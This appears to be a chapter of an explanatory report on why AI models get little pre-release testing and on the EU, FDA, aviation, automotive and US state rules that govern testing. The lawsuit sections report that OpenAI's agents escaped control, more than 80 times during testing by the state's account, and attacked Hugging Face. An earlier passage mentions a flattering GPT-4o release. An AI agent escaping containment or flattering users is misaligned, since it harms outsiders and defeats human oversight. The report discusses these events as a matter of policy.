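### Competition, faster tools and other people's losses

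OpenAI attributes its shorter testing to better tools, which is partly convincing. A computer can run thousands of test conversations in the time a person needs for a few. The company's development has also sped up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

Tools would have to be extremely good to explain the whole change. By the formula, testers would have to find faults about 26 times as fast to find as much in 7 days as in 180. Testers three times as fast would still need 60 days. Some work is also hard to speed up. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited subject experts to try their own biological scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice, so the pace depended on the experts. Automation also doesn't help find a fault that no test looks for. Two weeks after the Financial Times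 story, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, whose automated test results had looked good.

Competition fits the timing better. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and the financial stakes have grown since. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Customers can also switch to cheaper models that anyone may download and run. These pressures raise the cost of delay. But the possible loss from a serious fault has grown too, and the best testing time depends on the ratio of the two, so large sums alone do not explain short tests.

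Drug companies compete fiercely and still test their products for years, so competition alone cannot explain why AI models get less testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the difference to approval rules, liability, reputation and insurance, which penalize a drug company for its failures or keep it from selling an unsafe product. Doctors and patients also prefer medicines with a proven record, while buyers of AI often cannot tell how safe a model is.

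The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. For example, a fake intimate image harms the person it shows, even if that person has never been the AI company's customer. Even testing can harm outsiders, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

John Thornhill argues in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation. That threat gives every company some reason to test. But a careful company would suffer the same backlash if a careless rival caused the disaster, which weakens the incentive.

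The three explanations can all be true at once, and we cannot tell from testing times alone how much each contributes. Counting serious faults found after release would help, because they should become rarer as testing gets shorter if better tools are the main reason, and more common if the main reason is competition or losses that fall on others. The counts would have to be adjusted for how widely people use each model, and companies would have to report failures they would rather keep quiet.

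Companies that only use AI are less involved in the race to build it, and they seem to have different reasons for testing little. In the Microsoft survey and the interviews described earlier, the main complaints were manual effort, unreliable graders and not knowing how to act on a bad score.

The formula suggests another reason, which applies even to a shop with no competitors. Suppose the refund assistant would save the shop $200 a day in staff time, a serious fault would cost $20,000, and *p* and *k* are the same as before. The shop should then test for about 14 days. If its customers bear half the loss, for example because the assistant reveals their addresses to strangers, the shop's best testing time falls to zero.

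## What law and standards require

A government can make testing worthwhile for a company like the refund shop by requiring the tests or by making the company pay for harm to other people. Rules that require tests differ in whether the company must set its limits and pass marks beforehand, who chooses them, and who checks the results.

### The EU's testing duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires something close to the routine that SMIRK's makers followed. The European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended, requires companies to test high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit that allows for some errors, such as SMIRK's 7% of missed pedestrians. Companies must also reduce foreseeable risks, including those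 from misuse, and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

A company that sells software for screening job applications could decide in advance that the software may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants in each age group, and that a test must show this with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, the software would have to handle about 150 qualified applicants from each group without a wrongful rejection. Article 9 contains no numbers, so a competitor could set its limit at 20% and would only have to justify that as appropriate.

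The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, postponed its start by 16 months for uses on the Act's high-risk list and by a year for products. The duty will not cover most AI systems even then. The refund assistant, for example, is not on the list. The European Commission's *Article 43* covers who does the checking.

| High-risk system | Duty applies from | Who checks before sale |
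|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | December 2, 2027 | The company, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and border control | December 2, 2027 | The company |
| AI in products such as medical devices and elevators | August 2, 2028 | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | No direct duty, but the EU is to add similar requirements to the laws for these products | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law |

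Most companies in the second row will therefore choose their own pass mark and decide whether they have met it. National authorities can inspect their records later, and fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Commission may also extend outside checks to these systems.

Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the postponement. A company that follows a harmonized standard, a European standard that the Commission has officially recognized, is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonized standard was ready.

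EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures by which a company runs its development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a fundamental step toward compliance, but a company with excellent procedures can still produce a poor model. The standard closest to Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft. It has clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and test reports. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

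Leaving out a number is reasonable, since one number could hardly suit both face recognition and exam grading. But how strict Article 9 is will depend on what justification the standards require, and the people who draft them work largely out of public view. On November 27, 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

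The amendments also include a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duty starts, it can keep selling that type and model until it significantly changes the design. This protects buyers and sellers from sudden disruption, but also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off improvements afterwards.

### Planned changes to medical devices

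In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers generally need a new application when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a serious obstacle for manufacturers that want to retrain a model every few months.

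The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a way around it. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the plan's three parts. For a model that finds bleeding in brain scans, they might look like this:

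1. **The planned change.** The manufacturer will retrain the model on images from a second make of scanner. The model's purpose will stay the same.
2. **The method.** The manufacturer states which scans it will collect, how it will keep the test scans separate, and what result the new version must reach. For instance, the new version must find at least 95% of bleeds on each make of scanner.
3. **The impact assessment.** Retraining could make the model worse on the original scanner, so the manufacturer explains how its tests would reveal this.

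If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and keep the old version in use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance explains when a change outside the plan needs a new application. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan can no longer rely on the plan to avoid a new application.

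This is stricter than Article 9 in one way, because a regulator sees the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The manufacturer cannot lower the mark after a disappointing test without going back to the FDA. But the manufacturer runs the later tests itself, and it needs fresh test scans from time to time. The plan also works only for foreseeable changes, and a company whose product depends on another firm's language model may not know what the next version will be like.

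The AI Act makes a similar exception for systems that keep learning after sale. They do not need a new assessment for changes that the maker specified and documented at the first one.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that ordinary flight software is safe. Engineers who follow the standard trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

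For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The shop's refund function has two conditions, that the amount is above zero and that it is at most $100. Three tests are enough: $50 satisfies both, −$1 fails only the first, and $101 fails only the second.

Engineers can't learn much about a neural network from either method. The code that runs it is mostly loops that multiply and add, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way. But none of the model's learned numbers corresponds to a requirement. Processing a single image may run every line of the code, so full coverage is easy to reach and provides almost no evidence of whether the model recognizes a No Entry sign.

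The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Developers still trace requirements, but they do it through the data. They specify the operational design domain and the required performance, derive requirements for the training and test data, and show that the data meet them. They must also estimate how much worse the model may do on new inputs, check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and test again after adapting the model to the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

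Aviation also differs from the AI Act in that authorities publish tolerable failure rates for each degree of harm. Developers then work out a model's share, as Pai did for the sign detector. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the rate is about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a test would need three billion hours without a failure to show this. Engineers therefore have to rely on backup systems and limits on what a model can control, as well as tests.

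### Cars

Carmakers use several voluntary standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers failures that happen when nothing is broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, tests known dangerous scenarios, and searches for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI, including the data it uses, and calls for a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough.

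None of these standards sets a pass mark for a learned model, but EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, comes close. It suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk, and a public authority decides whether to approve the vehicle.

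Even this limit is too low to check before release by test driving alone, which would take 30 million hours without a death. The figure can still guide the design and the safety case, and later records can show whether the cars meet it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and federal agencies investigate problems afterwards, as they did with Waymo and the school buses.

### International standards on testing

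The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish general guidance on testing AI. Their 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, describes methods such as metamorphic testing and neuron coverage. A technical report gives information rather than requirements, so a company cannot comply with or violate it.

A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, is specifically about testing AI. Its overview appeared in 2025 as a technical specification, a form that ISO uses when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full standard. Other planned parts cover subjects including red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Another specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, explains how to measure and report the performance of models that sort inputs into classes.

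These documents help testers use the same terms and measures, which makes results easier to compare. They do not set the score a model must reach. Following them also gives a company no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because none is a harmonized standard. The European work is also far from complete. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published European AI standards and 35 in development.

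### State laws on frontier models

Three American states regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outsiders took part.

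New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

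None of the three laws sets a pass mark. Developers write their own thresholds, much as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, so a developer with a lax framework can comply more easily than one with a strict one. An auditor can usefully establish whether a company kept its promises, but this doesn't show whether the promises were good enough.

Incident reports could partly make up for this by showing which tests failed to predict problems. How much they help depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not have qualified under that category.

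### Lawsuits

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over that attack under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, broke its own policies, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

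The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The court has not ruled on the state's allegations.

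The case is unusual because the tests caused the harm. The state criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments, but some tests require this. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI did not contain or monitor the models properly. If a court failed to distinguish between these two complaints, companies might test less for dangerous abilities.

The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, they would pay at most $400,000 in total. But California's courts have also counted violations by the number of people misled, and if that were one million people, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. How well the fines deter violations therefore depends heavily on how the court counts them.

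Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI put speed to market above users' safety, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). The legal grounds include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). To prove negligence, Florida must show that OpenAI was not careful enough, so thorough testing would help the company's defense. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, so testing would help the company only by preventing harm.

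Test records can also be used against a company, because a record of a fault known before release is strong evidence of carelessness. A cynical manager may therefore prefer not to test. A legal duty to test reduces this temptation by making a missing test evidence against the company too. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, takes this approach. It treats software as a product and requires courts to presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

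Lawsuits don't require officials to guess the right pass mark in advance. But they come after the harm, take years, and work poorly when victims cannot tell which system hurt them. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that a model made the decision.

### Better tests or more paperwork

Rules give a company the strongest financial reason to test when it cannot sell without approval. A medical device maker earns nothing from an unapproved product, so good test results bring in money directly. A company that assesses its own compliance with the AI Act has a weaker reason, because inadequate testing loses it money only if an authority finds out.

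Suppose a company with €10 billion in annual revenue has a 5% chance of receiving the largest possible fine, €300 million. The expected cost is €15 million. If each day of delay costs the company €2 million, the risk of a fine justifies about a week of extra testing. More frequent inspections could justify more testing without a larger fine.

Companies may be able to satisfy many of these rules by writing documents, without changing their tests. The only harmonized standard so far concerns procedures, and the state laws center on published frameworks. Still, written limits have some value even when nobody enforces them. Outsiders would not know that SMIRK's makers used a looser limit than their original one if the makers had not published both.

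Rules can also favor large companies. Paperwork that costs $500,000 is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 10% for one that earns $5 million. New York and California impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares small companies but leaves their models largely unregulated. The EU lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

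A simplified form does not reduce the number of trials. The company with the hiring software needs about 150 qualified applicants from each age group whether it has ten employees or 10,000. Regulators could reduce this work by collecting test cases for common uses and running them on every company's system. They would have to keep the cases private and replace them regularly.
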